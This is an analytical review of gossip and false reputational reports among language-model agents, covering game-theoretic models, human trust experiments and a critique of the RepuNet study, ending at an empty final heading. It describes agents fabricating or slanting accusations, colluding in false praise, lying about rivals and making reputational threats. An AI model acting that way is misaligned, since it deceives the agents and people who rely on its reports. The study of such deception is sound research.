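# Gossip and False Reputational Reports Among Language-Model Agents

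## Gossip, reputation and the ways a report can be false

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. It usually has a memory and can send messages or use tools such as a browser or a payment account. When agents trade or work together, one may tell another about the conduct of a third. This is gossip as research on cooperation commonly defines it, a report or judgement about an absent third party. Among people, gossip helps groups reward those who help and avoid those who cheat, but it also gives liars an easy way to damage rivals.

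### Why an agent relies on reports

Agents already deal with many partners on people's behalf. In one small example, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents interviewed the company's employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, then ran a week-long market for them with $100 each to spend. The agents wrote the listings, haggled and struck 186 deals for real goods. Colleagues who have to hand over goods in person have good reason to deal honestly, but strangers trading through agents in an open market may not. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of such markets, describes how an agent, or whoever controls it, can build up good ratings, take one large dishonest gain and come back under a new identity.

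An agent that deals with the same partners repeatedly can learn from its own experience. In *Diagon* (2026), a test labour market in which agents post jobs for one another, reciprocal trading pairs became far more common than chance would produce, and a poster's payment history correlated strongly with its final wealth. Agents' private memories account for much of this. But an agent has no memory of a partner it has never met, so it has to rely on what others report unless the platform keeps a reliable record of past transactions.

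Every piece of gossip involves a gossiper who makes the report, a listener who hears it, and a target, the person or agent it concerns. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, use a broad definition in which the target is either absent or unaware of what the gossiper says. They had 309 Dutch adults log such exchanges for ten days and found that positive reports were nearly as common as negative ones (32.6% and 35.9%), with the rest neutral. *Silence Is Golden* proposes a narrower definition, which covers only information that the sender would not have shared in front of the target. The broad definition fits agents better, because an agent may post an accusation on a public board where the target could read it, and listeners then face the same problem as if the agent had sent it privately.

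Talk between programs may not count as gossip, since people gossip partly to bond with the listener or to vent a grudge. In *AI gossip* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025), Krueger and Osler grant that chatbots have no consciousness and no such motives, but argue that they gossip anyway because their talk has the form and content of gossip. A speaker tells a hearer something about an absent subject that goes beyond common knowledge and typically accuses the subject of breaking a norm. Their example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. When users later asked other companies' chatbots about him, the replies gave his career details and then attacked his character; one from Meta's Llama 3 ended "I hate Kevin Roose". Krueger and Osler also call gossip between chatbots "feral", because no hearer's sense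 of what is plausible limits the exaggeration. The Roose case only weakly supports this claim, because the known replies went to humans who had asked for them, and it is conjecture that the gossip passed between chatbots through text that companies scraped for training. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents check one another's claims, and for that purpose it is enough to define gossip by its form. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) takes the same approach. It reports evaluative talk about absent third parties on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and leaves open whether this talk serves relationships there as it does among people.

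### The donation game

Two agents that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by direct reciprocity, in which each repays the other. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have a record of helping others, so third parties repay the help. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* says that direct reciprocity relies on an individual's own memories of a partner, while indirect reciprocity relies on the collective memory of a group. The biologist Richard Alexander introduced the term "indirect reciprocity", and *Stern-Judging* credits Nowak and Sigmund with the evolutionary model that brought gossip and reputation into the theory.

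The standard test case is the donation game. A donor can give up *c* so that a recipient gains *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. If the donor refuses, neither agent gains or loses anything. Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 3, and two agents each take one turn as donor. Each ends with 2 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other with 3. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* gives the general payoffs. They create a dilemma because refusing leaves an agent better off by *c* whatever the other one does, yet two agents that both refuse do worse than two that both help.

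Reputation can reward an agent for helping even if the recipient never repays it. Suppose agent A gives up 1 point to help B. Agent C hears of this and later gives up 1 point to help A, who receives 3. A ends up 2 points ahead. If a fourth agent, D, instead falsely tells C that A refused to help B, C keeps its point and A misses out on 3 points, three times what it gave up to help B. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021) point out in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* that two cooperators who distrust each other because of a false report may both defect, which makes the false reputation look correct. Whether helping still benefits the helper in the long run depends on how often agents learn the truth about those they might help.

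This game suits the study of gossip because an experimenter can rule out direct reciprocity. In the version that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses with language-model agents, no pair meets more than once, so a self-interested agent has a reason to help only if future donors learn that it helped.

### How a report comes to be false

A gossiper can make an honest mistake. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, model one kind of mistake as a fixed probability μ that a player receives the opposite of the reputation it earned. If μ is 0.05, one assessment in twenty is wrong on average, for cooperators and defectors alike. A language-model agent might make an honest mistake by misreading a transaction log or confusing two agents with similar names.

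Slanting starts from real conduct and selects, exaggerates or colours it to mislead. In the donation game, for example, a donor in good standing may refuse to help a recipient in bad standing without losing its own good standing, under the social norms that theorists call the "leading eight", which Glynatsi and colleagues set out. A gossiper who reports only that "A refused to help B", and leaves out that B was a known defector, has said something literally true. A listener who looks up the transaction will find the refusal and may be more misled than before.

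A fabrication is a report of conduct that the gossiper knows did not happen or has no evidence for. Language models sometimes generate false statements with no discernible purpose, and an accusation made this way without evidence is a fabrication whether or not the agent had anything like an intention. A researcher can identify a fabrication by comparing the report with the records the agent had at the time. To show that the agent lied, the researcher also needs evidence that those records contradicted the report and that the agent made it regardless.

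A gossiper can falsify the source as well as the content. "People say that A cheats" commits the speaker to less than "I saw A cheat", and it gives the listener no one to check with. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes an earlier study that used written scenarios in several languages. Participants were more likely to present information as second-hand when it was false, and this tendency was stronger when the characters were competing for a scarce resource.

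Collusive gossipers coordinate false praise of one another and false criticism of others. Even if their reports are no more inventive than a lone liar's, they do more harm when a listener treats agreement as confirmation and so trusts the matching reports more than it would trust any one alone.

Silence can also mislead. In *Nasty and Noble Notes*, some participants stood to gain if a defector exploited the next person. In one study, these participants kept quiet about defectors more often than they lied or told the truth about them. An agent that asks around and hears nothing bad has therefore learned little, unless it knows that the others would have reported bad behavior.

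*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that almost all models and experiments on reputation assume honest gossip. Most of the exceptions treat false gossip as noise. Wu and colleagues explain that noise is a poor stand-in for lying because outside factors set its level, and modellers usually hold it constant. Lying is a strategy, so it spreads if it benefits the liar, even if it is rare at first.

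Their model also shows when it pays. The gossiper stays out of the game but has a stake in the players: *V*<sub>r</sub> in the listener's payoff and *V*<sub>t</sub> in the target's. A stake is positive if the gossiper gains when the other party does well and negative if it gains when that party does badly. In the donation game, a listener who hears that the target is a cooperator helps, paying *c* and giving *b*. A favourable report is thus worth *V*<sub>t</sub>*b* − *V*<sub>r</sub>*c* to the gossiper, and an unfavourable one is worth zero. Honesty about a cooperator pays only when

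*V*<sub>t</sub>*b* > *V*<sub>r</sub>*c*.

Under the earlier payoffs, a gossiper who is mildly friendly to the listener (*V*<sub>r</sub> = 0.2) and a rival of the target (*V*<sub>t</sub> = −0.5) gets −1.5 − 0.2 = −1.7 from praise and 0 from an accusation. The target's actual conduct doesn't affect these payoffs, so the rival does best to accuse the guilty and the innocent alike, and its accusation carries no information. This result depends on the model's assumption that listeners believe whatever they hear.

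### What a listener can do

Verification means checking a report against evidence that does not come from the gossiper, such as a payment record or the account of a witness who dealt with the target directly. In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) describe an experiment in which students in one condition could ask for a second report about the same target, a limited form of verification they call cross-checking. Its value depends on whether the second source knows anything that the first did not.

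Discounting is giving a report less weight because of who made it, why, or how well evidence supports it. A listener can discount a report even when there is no evidence to check. A small probability calculation shows what determines how much the listener should discount. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

Suppose that one agent in ten is a defector, and that a gossiper accuses 90% of the defectors it reports on and 20% of the cooperators. Among 1,000 agents there are 100 defectors, of whom it accuses 90, and 900 cooperators, of whom it accuses 180. That makes 270 accused agents, 90 of them guilty:

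P(defector | accusation) = 90 / (90 + 180) ≈ 33%.

The accusation raises the probability of defection from 10% to 33%, but two in three accused agents are still innocent. A listener who considers only that this gossiper catches nine in ten defectors will overlook the many cooperators it could accuse by mistake.

Now suppose a second gossiper with the same error rates accuses the same target. If it judged independently, it will have accused 81 of the 90 guilty agents and 36 of the 180 innocent ones, so the probability that the target is guilty rises to 81/117, or 69%. If it repeated what the first gossiper said, it would have accused all 270, and the probability stays at 33%. The two messages may read alike, so the listener needs to know where the second one came from. Even without copying, two accusations may not be independent, because agents that run on the same language model and read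 the same ambiguous log may make the same mistake.

Motive affects the calculation through the rate of false accusations. If the first gossiper is a competitor that accuses 60% of cooperators instead of 20%, its accusation raises the probability of defection from 10% to only 90/630, or about 14%. If a rival accuses everyone, the probability stays at 10% and the listener should ignore the report.

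People do not seem to follow this arithmetic closely. Participants in the Dutch study gave the gossip they received an average truth rating of 6.37 out of 7, and called 63% of it definitely true. Dores Cruz and colleagues found that belief was slightly lower when receivers saw a conflict of interest between the gossiper and the target, or between the gossiper and themselves. The number of people who had passed on the same report made no detectable difference. Nobody checked whether the gossip was true, so the receivers' trust may have been justified, and ratings this close to the top of the scale leave little room for a second source to raise them. The findings still give a human baseline for comparison with agents.

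### A report and the threat of one

A reputational threat is a statement that a damaging report will follow unless the target complies with a demand. The report may be true. If the target complies, no listener hears it, so the outcome to measure is whether the target changed its conduct. Discounting matters only before the report is made, because a target that expects listeners to discount the accusation has less reason to comply. Research on people also uses "threat of gossip" in a weaker sense. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* applies the phrase to experiments on how people behave when others might talk about them, and that prospect can improve conduct without anyone making a demand.

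## How much inaccuracy gossip can bear: models and experiments with people

### When helping pays despite false reports

Suppose an agent in the donation game is the donor in one round and the recipient in the next, each time with a new partner. Helping costs it *c* now. If the next donor hears that it helped, and helps in turn, it receives *b* one round later. A payoff next round is worth less than one today, because the agent is impatient or because the game may end first. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, covers both reasons: a point next round is worth δ points now. Helping pays if δ*b* is at least *c*, that is, if

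δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

Now let some reports be false. With probability *q* the next donor hears that a cooperator defected, and with probability *f* it hears that a defector cooperated. An agent that helps then receives *b* with probability 1 − *q*, and an agent that refuses receives it with probability *f*. Helping raises the chance of a reward by only 1 − *q* − *f*, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ *c* / (*b*(1 − *q* − *f*)).

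With *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.20 when all reports are true. If a fifth of cooperators and a fifth of defectors are reported wrongly (*q* = *f* = 0.2), the minimum rises to 0.33. At *q* = *f* = 0.4 it reaches 1.0, so an agent that discounts the future at all does better by refusing to cooperate.

This illustration rests on strong assumptions. Only the latest report counts, donors believe it, and everyone else already helps those with good reports. When a donor refuses to help someone with a bad report, no one reports the refusal as a defection. If they did, one false accusation would also damage the reputation of the donor who acted on it.

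Only the sum of the two error rates matters, so false praise of defectors weakens the incentive to help as much as false accusations of cooperators. Listeners who discount reports to protect themselves from liars also weaken this incentive. If donors act on reports half the time and otherwise treat everyone alike, the reward for helping halves again, and the requirement at *q* = *f* = 0.2 rises from 0.33 to 0.67.

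Simulations have found cooperation to be more fragile than this. *Will Any Gossip Do?* (Fonseca and Peters, 2017) describes a model by Rauwolf and colleagues in which cooperation fell sharply once more than 20% of messages reversed what an agent had done. Roberts found a similar pattern when random values replaced more than 30% of messages, which makes about 15% of all messages wrong if cooperators and defectors are equally common. The condition above, at five to one, holds until *q* + *f* reaches 0.8. It is more lenient because it only tests whether helping benefits an agent when everyone else already acts on reports, while the simulations also test whether agents that act on reports do better than agents that ignore them. In another evolutionary model, by Gelfand and colleagues, agents followed one of six strategies for exchanging gossip, and cooperation thrived only when the gossip was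 accurate (Stanford University, 2024).

### People who receive unreliable gossip

People did better than the simulations suggested. Fonseca and Peters put 288 volunteers into networks of twelve to play 15 rounds of a trust game. Half were investors, who received 10 units each round and could send any number of them to a trustee (the experiment's term is "agent"). The software multiplied this amount by six or by three, depending on the trustee's type, and the trustee chose how much to return. Pairs changed every round and nobody had a name or number, so an investor could learn about a trustee's past only through a message.

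The four treatments differed in that message. In Truth, the software gave investors an accurate summary of the trustee's last round. In Gossip, the previous investor wrote the message and could lie. Inaccurate worked like Gossip, except that each message had a 50% chance of describing a different trustee, and both sides knew this. In No Message, investors received no message.

| Treatment | Correlation of reported with actual return | Units sent, rounds 11–15 | Share returned, rounds 11–15 | Investor's average payoff per round |
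|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.00 | 7.1 | 38% | 15.0 |
| Gossip | 0.80 | 7.0 | 37% | 14.9 |
| Inaccurate | 0.26 | 5.6 | 28% | 11.1 |
| No Message | none | 4.6 | 17% | 9.7 |

About 20% of the messages that investors wrote contained something false, yet Gossip did as well as Truth. Misdirecting half the messages did harm, but trustees still returned clearly more than they did with no messages. The evidence on trust is weaker, since the amounts investors sent in Inaccurate and No Message were not statistically distinguishable. These results are roughly what the condition for helping predicts. Swapping half of all reports for reports about someone else makes *q* + *f* about one half, which doubles the patience needed for good conduct but does not make good conduct impossible.

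Investors also discounted the reports. In Truth, they sent 6.6 units more to a trustee who had reportedly returned over 40% than to one who had reportedly returned nothing. The gap was 4.6 units in Gossip and 2.5 in Inaccurate. Trustees in Gossip still returned as much as trustees in Truth, perhaps because they overestimated how closely investors followed the messages. Fonseca and Peters point out that misdirected messages may also have helped by giving investors information about trustees in general. Investors could also avoid a suspect trustee cheaply by sending nothing, an option that agents do not always have.

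Among investors who admitted lying, 53% said they had exaggerated bad conduct to punish it, 26% said they had exaggerated good conduct to reward it, and 16% said they had lied to compete with other investors. Most of the lies were therefore not attempts to cheat the listener. But nobody could gain money by lying in this experiment, so it probably understates how much rivals would lie if they could profit from it.

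Peters and Fonseca (2020), in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, added a motive to lie to a similar game. They ran 20 groups of 16 people and, in half the groups, split the investors into two teams, with a bonus of five Australian dollars for each member of the team that earned more. Competing investors lied in 43% of their messages to the other team and in 20% of those to their own. Without competition, the rates were 19% and 21%. Investors competed with the people who received their gossip, not the people it described, so the experiment did not test lies about rivals.

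Listeners took the speaker's motive into account. Without competition, a report that a trustee had returned half of what it received, rather than nothing, raised the amount sent by 5.2 units. Under competition, the same report raised it by 3.4 units when it came from a teammate and 1.7 when it came from an opponent. Listeners therefore discounted teammates' reports too, although teammates lied no more often than people in the groups without competition. Neither trust nor the share returned fell measurably under competition. This offers limited reassurance, because the trustees did not know that investors were competing and so had no reason to expect anyone to ignore their reputations.

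Peters and Fonseca also distinguished two kinds of lie. Exaggeration makes a bad trustee look worse or a good one look better, while misrepresentation makes a good trustee look bad or a bad one look good. In the groups without competition, a trustee's treatment in the next round was more closely tied to its past conduct after exaggerated gossip than after true gossip. After misrepresentation, that link disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed. Only misrepresentation corresponds to *q* and *f*, since a defector described as a worse defector still has the right label. The overall lie rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and a count of the lies that lead listeners to treat the target wrongly would be more useful.

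People who recognize a lie may still not punish the liar. Fonseca and Peters conclude in *Is It Costly to Deceive?* that people are good at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty.

### Disagreement and shared bias

In these experiments, one report reached only the person about to meet the target. In a larger population, listeners may hold different opinions of the same agent, which can ruin the reputations of agents that have done nothing wrong. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) models how gossip brings opinions together. Its population contains agents that always help, agents that never help, and discriminators, which help only recipients they consider good. After each round, every agent privately judges each donor by how it treated one randomly chosen recipient. Agents then gossip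 by repeatedly consulting a random peer and adopting that peer's opinion of the target.

Suppose discriminator A refuses to help B because A thinks B is bad. An observer who thinks B is good considers the refusal unjustified and thinks less of A. Stern Judging, one of the three social norms in the model, approves of helping the good and refusing the bad, and condemns the reverse. Under this norm, a discriminator looks good only to observers who share its opinion of the recipient.

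A calculation from the model's equations shows that a good reputation can become a matter of luck even when nobody lies or misreads an action. In a population of discriminators only, where 80% of the others consider each agent good and these opinions are independent, two agents agree about a third with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So only 68% of opinions are favourable after one fresh round of judgements. The share falls to 56% and then 51% in the next two rounds, and settles at 50%.

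Gossip can stop this slide by making opinions agree. Kawakatsu and colleagues derive the minimum amount of gossip needed to stabilize cooperation, which depends on the benefit and cost of helping, the social norm and the rates of error. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) explains that opinions remain purely private without gossip, while unlimited gossip gives each agent a single public reputation. If random noise affects transmission, agents must gossip for longer, according to SciTechDaily's summary of Kawakatsu and colleagues' work.

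Gossip that tends to turn good opinions into bad ones, or bad into good, can either help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias. The condition for helping cannot account for bias that promotes cooperation, since every false report there weakens the incentive to help. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, agreement can support cooperation even when the shared opinion is wrong. If everyone wrongly thinks B is bad, B loses help it deserved, but A can refuse to help B without losing standing, so the error spreads no further. The model treats bias as a fixed feature of transmission, so it cannot be used to predict how a population would fare if some agents chose whom to slander and when.

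### When dishonest gossip beats honest gossip

In the donation game, a gossiper with a stake *V*<sub>t</sub> in the target and *V*<sub>r</sub> in the listener gains from honesty about a cooperator only when *V*<sub>t</sub>*b* > *V*<sub>r</sub>*c*. For a defector the inequality reverses, because the truth saves the listener *c* and makes the target lose *b*. Wu and colleagues analyze three other games and derive a general rule. A gossiper should always be honest if it has a positive stake in each party that the truth helps and a negative stake in each party that the truth hurts. It should always lie if both signs are reversed. In mixed cases it has to compare the sizes of the gains and losses.

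Suppose a listener would give up some of its own payoff to punish a defector, so the truth leaves both worse off. Under the rule, a gossiper that wishes both well should hide the defection, and one that wishes both ill should report it accurately. If the listener and the gossip's target can gain only by working together, the truth about a cooperator helps both, and a gossiper with a stake in their success has no reason to lie. An agent's honesty in one task is therefore weak evidence about its honesty in another with different payoffs.

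In a simulation by Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), summarized by Fonseca and Peters, inaccurate gossip made defectors in a prisoner's dilemma more successful, especially when it spread widely and quickly. Populations with private opinions need wide, rapid gossip in order to agree, so the gossip that resolves honest disagreement can also spread lies. In a later simulation by Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), cited by Wu and colleagues, dishonest gossip could undermine cooperation in the long run even if few agents used it at the start. In a related experiment with people by Pfeiffer and colleagues, cited by Fonseca and Peters, cooperation was substantially lower when players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma could buy and sell good reputations between rounds.

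### Several partial statements

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, a 2022 agent-based modelling paper in *Scientific Reports*, gives reason to doubt that a listener can escape these problems by collecting more reports. In its model, agents meet in pairs, choose whether to cooperate, and then tell their current partner about their previous one. Each agent therefore hears many reports about the others, each covering a single encounter. It combines these with its own experience and cooperates more readily with partners who have a good reputation.

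The modellers compared three kinds of gossiper with a population that relied only on first-hand experience. Pro-social gossipers always tell the truth. Pro-self gossipers always claim that their previous partner defected. Emotion-venting gossipers report defections truthfully but don't report cooperation. When partners met at random and agents responded directly to reputation, pro-social gossip did no better than first-hand experience, and the other two kinds did much worse.

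Truthful gossip brought no gain because agents began with an average 50% chance of cooperating, so good and bad news cancelled out. In a largely uncooperative group, even honest reports were mostly bad news and lowered cooperation further, since agents cooperate less with partners who have bad reputations. In this model, more information helps only if there is enough good conduct to report.

The emotion-venting gossipers matter more for agents that try to verify what they hear. Each of their statements is true and would pass a check against the records, but the set is slanted because they never report cooperation. A listener who knew this could treat silence as weak evidence of cooperation. Agents in the model never assess how reliable a gossiper is, so they can't make this adjustment, and the harm may be smaller among listeners who do assess reliability. The paper also describes two human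 experiments by Sommerfeld and colleagues, which suggest that completeness is the important factor. Compared with direct observation, single statements based on incomplete information lowered cooperation, while statements based on complete information raised it, whether people received one or several.

### Agents that learn under gossip

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) study gossip among agents that learn their own strategies. Each agent is a deep Q-network rather than a language model. This kind of neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, but the agents judge others by fixed rules that the researchers wrote. Their opinions are numbers between −1 and 1, whereas the agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* write their judgements in free text. To gossip, an agent replaces its opinion of a target with the average opinion among all agents within a set distance.

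In the first test, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in randomly redrawn groups of five. An agent's opinion of another rose when it saw that agent cooperate and fell when that agent exploited it. Agents with reputations learned to cooperate in about 95% of rounds, while agents without them learned to defect. How far gossip travelled made little difference, possibly because each agent saw four others directly in every round and soon knew most of the population.

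The 95% figure is weaker evidence about gossip than it seems, because Wu and Silva add each agent's reputation directly to its reward. Moving from the worst reputation to the best is worth 2 points a round, while defecting always gains exactly 1. The agents may have learned to cooperate because the training rewarded them for a good reputation, whether or not others would have withheld cooperation from an agent with a bad one.

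Gossip had a clearer effect in Harvest, a simulated field where ten agents gather apples that stop growing back in any patch they strip bare. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Without reputations, the agents exhausted the field and average returns fell to roughly 50. With reputations, returns rose above 110. Sharing opinions across the whole population produced the highest returns and the most sustainable harvests, but also the least equality. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover. Gossip limited to nearby agents kept most of the benefit without the loss of equality.

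These results assume that agents report their opinions truthfully, and Wu and Silva leave false assessments of competitors to future work. Their averaging rule would offer little protection against such reports because it gives every neighbour the same weight, whatever its motive. An agent that kept repeating a false opinion would shift the others' opinions toward it, and only new observations of the target would correct them. With population-wide gossip, the lie would also reach every agent able to fire the beam.

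## RepuNet: agents that rate the gossip they hear

The language-model agents in RepuNet first judge how credible a report is, whereas Wu and Silva's agents averaged every opinion within reach, whoever held it. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* to find out whether reputations can stop groups of agents from sliding into mutual defection ("MASs" are multi-agent systems). A longer preprint with the same title (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts, which are very important because no formula updates a reputation. At each step, the language model reads a description of the situation and writes its judgement.

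### From an encounter to a cut tie

Suppose agent A deals with agent B and then talks to agent C. The process runs as follows.

1. A and B interact, for example by playing a round of the prisoner's dilemma. A writes or revises a reputation for B and decides whether to form a tie to B, or to keep the one it has. A tie means that A is willing to deal with B again.
2. A judges whether B's behaviour satisfied it, going by the values in A's own character description, and decides whether to gossip about B.
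3. If A decides to gossip, it picks a listener from its network, using the reputations it has stored. It picks C.
4. C condenses what A told it into a few simple sentences about B.
5. C rates the credibility of this summary on a five-level scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible". In the same reply it decides whether to pass the gossip on.
6. C stores the target, the gossiper, the summary and the rating, then writes or revises its own reputation for B. If C already had an opinion of B, it takes that into account.
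7. If C has a tie to B, it decides whether to keep or cut it.

A reputation consists of a short text and a score from −1 to 1. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, an agent is described as "too self-centered". The prompt lists trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence as the traits to consider. Each agent also keeps a self-reputation, its own estimate of how others see it.

Gossip can end a tie but not create one. C can drop B after hearing something bad about it, but C cannot form a tie to an agent it has never met, even if A strongly recommends that agent. Praise can still raise C's score for B, and agents sometimes choose partners by score.

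### What the credibility rating rests on

Ren and colleagues added the rating because people may exaggerate or misrepresent to improve their own standing or to harm others. The listener bases the rating on its own view of the gossiper's reputation and on the share of gossip it heard earlier that seemed unreliable. A better reputation and a lower share both make the new report more credible. The prompt includes the number of earlier reports and how many of them the listener rated "uncredible" or "very uncredible". When the listener then updates the target's reputation, it is instructed to trust credible gossip more, but the instructions do not specify how much more.

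C discounts the report without verifying it, either by looking up what B did or by asking a second witness. C uses its own experience of B only when it revises B's reputation, after it has rated the report.

The gossiper's reputation is a reasonable clue, but it reflects conduct in general, so an agent that cooperates in every round and lies only about one rival would earn a high score and have its lies believed. Neither input covers what the gossiper stands to gain, although in the model by Wu and colleagues, whether a gossiper benefits from lying depends on its stakes in the other two parties. The rule also favours whoever speaks first. If A falsely accuses B and C believes it, B's reputation with C falls, which gives C a reason to rate B's defence as less credible when B says that A lied.

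The second input is weak in a different way because it consists of C's own past ratings, which nobody checks against the facts. If C has believed every report, true or false, the share it rated not credible is zero, which supports believing the next one. The share also pools all gossipers. Suppose C has heard 20 reports and rated only five not credible, all from a persistent liar. When an honest agent makes the next report, C is told that a quarter of earlier gossip was not credible. To work out the odds that the report is true, C would need the error rate of that particular gossiper.

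Second-hand gossip makes this harder. C's stored record has room for only one gossiper, so if C repeats A's story to a fourth agent, that agent will judge it by C's reputation, though only A dealt with B. If A also tells the fourth agent directly, that agent hears the same accusation twice, and neither input to the rating would show that both reports came from A.

### Twenty agents and three dilemmas

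Ren and colleagues placed 20 agents in three scenarios. All ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and began with no ties to one another. Some were described as self-interested and others as prosocial. In the preprint's energy-saving and investment scenarios, ten agents are described as putting their own comfort or profit first and ten as willing to make sacrifices for the group. The self-interested descriptions do not mention lying about others.

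The first scenario is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the energy-saving scenario, residents decide whether to join a voluntary programme to use less electricity. Joining lowers demand for everyone but makes the resident somewhat less comfortable. Residents interact through conversation, and each can change its decision every five rounds. In the investment scenario, a trustee proposes how to share the proceeds, and an investor decides whether to accept and how much to invest. The sum doubles, and the trustee then either keeps to the agreement or takes more than its share.

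The researchers ran each scenario five times, ending each run once cooperation had settled. They also ran the system without gossip, without reputations, and without either, to find out which parts mattered. The table gives cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged across the five runs. Cooperation here means cooperative moves in the prisoner's dilemma, participation in the energy programme and successful investments.

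| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 (±0.04) | 0.85 (±0.03) | 0.98 (±0.02) |
| Without gossip | 0.90 (±0.04) | 0.81 (±0.04) | 0.96 (±0.01) |
| Without reputations | 0.46 (±0.21) | 0.29 (±0.07) | 0.26 (±0.34) |
| Without either | 0.09 (±0.07) | 0.19 (±0.06) | 0.17 (±0.08) |

Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed either the reputations or the whole system, but only the bottom row fits that claim. Agents that could gossip but formed no reputations still cooperated at rates of 0.46, 0.29 and 0.26. The last figure has a margin of 0.34, which suggests that the investment runs ended very differently from one another.

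### How much gossip added

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02. If the margins in the table are standard deviations across the five runs, t-tests on each pair give t-values of about 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0, all below the 5% threshold of 2.3. If the margins are standard errors, the evidence is even weaker. Cooperation fell in all three comparisons, so gossip may well have helped a little, but five runs are too few to establish that.

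Gossip also had little room to improve results in the investment scenario, since agents without it already reached 0.96 and it could have added at most 0.04. Ren and colleagues conclude that direct encounters have more influence than gossip, which is true in this setting but may not hold in larger groups. According to the preprint, the investment scenario ran for 100 rounds. If each agent dealt with one partner per round, it met each of the 19 others about five times on average, and by the end it had little need for other agents' opinions.

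The bottom two rows suggest that gossip matters more when agents have less other information. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with neither gossip nor reputations cooperated at a rate of 0.09, and gossip alone raised this to 0.46. The gains in the other two scenarios were about 0.1, though the gain in the investment scenario is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Gossip and stored reputations seem partly to serve the same purpose, so adding gossip to a group that already has reputations changes little. A market in which most partners are strangers is closer to the conditions in the bottom rows, so the reliability of gossip would matter more there than the top rows suggest.

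The large effect of reputations is hard to interpret because removing them takes away both the agents' opinions of others and their self-reputations. An agent that regularly has to assess its own honesty and helpfulness may cooperate more even if nobody would avoid it for defecting. A run with self-reputations but no opinions of others would separate the two explanations. The distinction matters for gossip because a false report can do less damage in a group whose members cooperate because of how they describe themselves.

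### Why the gossip was mostly praise

In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. In one example, an agent announced that it wanted to gossip about Isabella, then called her view of the programme "just remarkable". Agents that others talked about more often also had higher reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast the agents' positive gossip with that of people, who they say prefer negative gossip. The Dutch diary study found that people shared positive and negative gossip about equally often, so the agents' gossip was far more favourable than people's, but people's gossip was less negative than Ren and colleagues suggest.

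To measure tone, the researchers ran the messages through twitter-roberta-base-sentiment, a small language model trained to classify tweets as positive, neutral or negative. They scored these labels +1, 0 and −1, weighted each by the classifier's confidence and averaged the results. The paper does not explain how this average, which is not a share of messages, leads to the 90% figure. The classifier also measures tone rather than content. It might well label "Ben is a lovely neighbour, though he never joins in" as positive, although that is a damaging report in this scenario.

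The model's politeness is one possible cause. Developers train chat models to be agreeable, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* notes that such models often cooperate even when it does not serve their interests. They may also praise others too readily, though that study's finding concerns actions, not tone. Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with other language models as a robustness check, but they analyzed tone only in the energy-saving scenario, so their results don't show whether a blunter model would have gossiped differently.

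The prompts could also have contributed. When an agent decides whether to gossip, it reads that sharing a differing view with a friend can be "effective and constructive", which may discourage harsh remarks. Other wording could encourage them. The form on which the listener summarises the gossip calls the target the "complained agent", as if every report were a complaint. But the listener fills in the form after the gossiper has spoken, so the label could influence only what the listener repeats to others.

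The scenario may explain most of the praise by itself. By the end, 85% of the residents had joined the programme, so accurate gossip would have been mostly favourable. A refusal to join also gives no particular person a reason to complain, because it makes things slightly worse for everyone, whereas a cheating trustee takes money from one investor. And because the residents interact by talking, their gossip can concern what someone said about the programme rather than what they did, as with the praise for Isabella's opinion.

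Comparing gossip about residents who joined with gossip about residents who refused would help to settle the matter. If agents praised both equally, the tone came from the model or the prompts. The condition without reputations allows another comparison, because agents still gossiped there but only 29% participated at the end. If 90% of the gossip in that condition was still positive, it could not have reflected the residents' conduct. Ren and colleagues report neither comparison.

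How much the gossip could encourage cooperation depends on whether praise followed conduct. If agents praised 90% of cooperators and 90% of defectors, then *q* would be 0.1 and *f* would be 0.9 in the condition for helping. The term 1 − *q* − *f* would be zero, and gossip would give nobody a reason to cooperate. If praise followed conduct, the same 90% rate of praise could be highly informative. Praise also gives listeners no reason to cut a tie, and cutting ties is the only way gossip can directly change the network. That may be another reason why removing gossip made so little difference.

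### What the design can show about reliability

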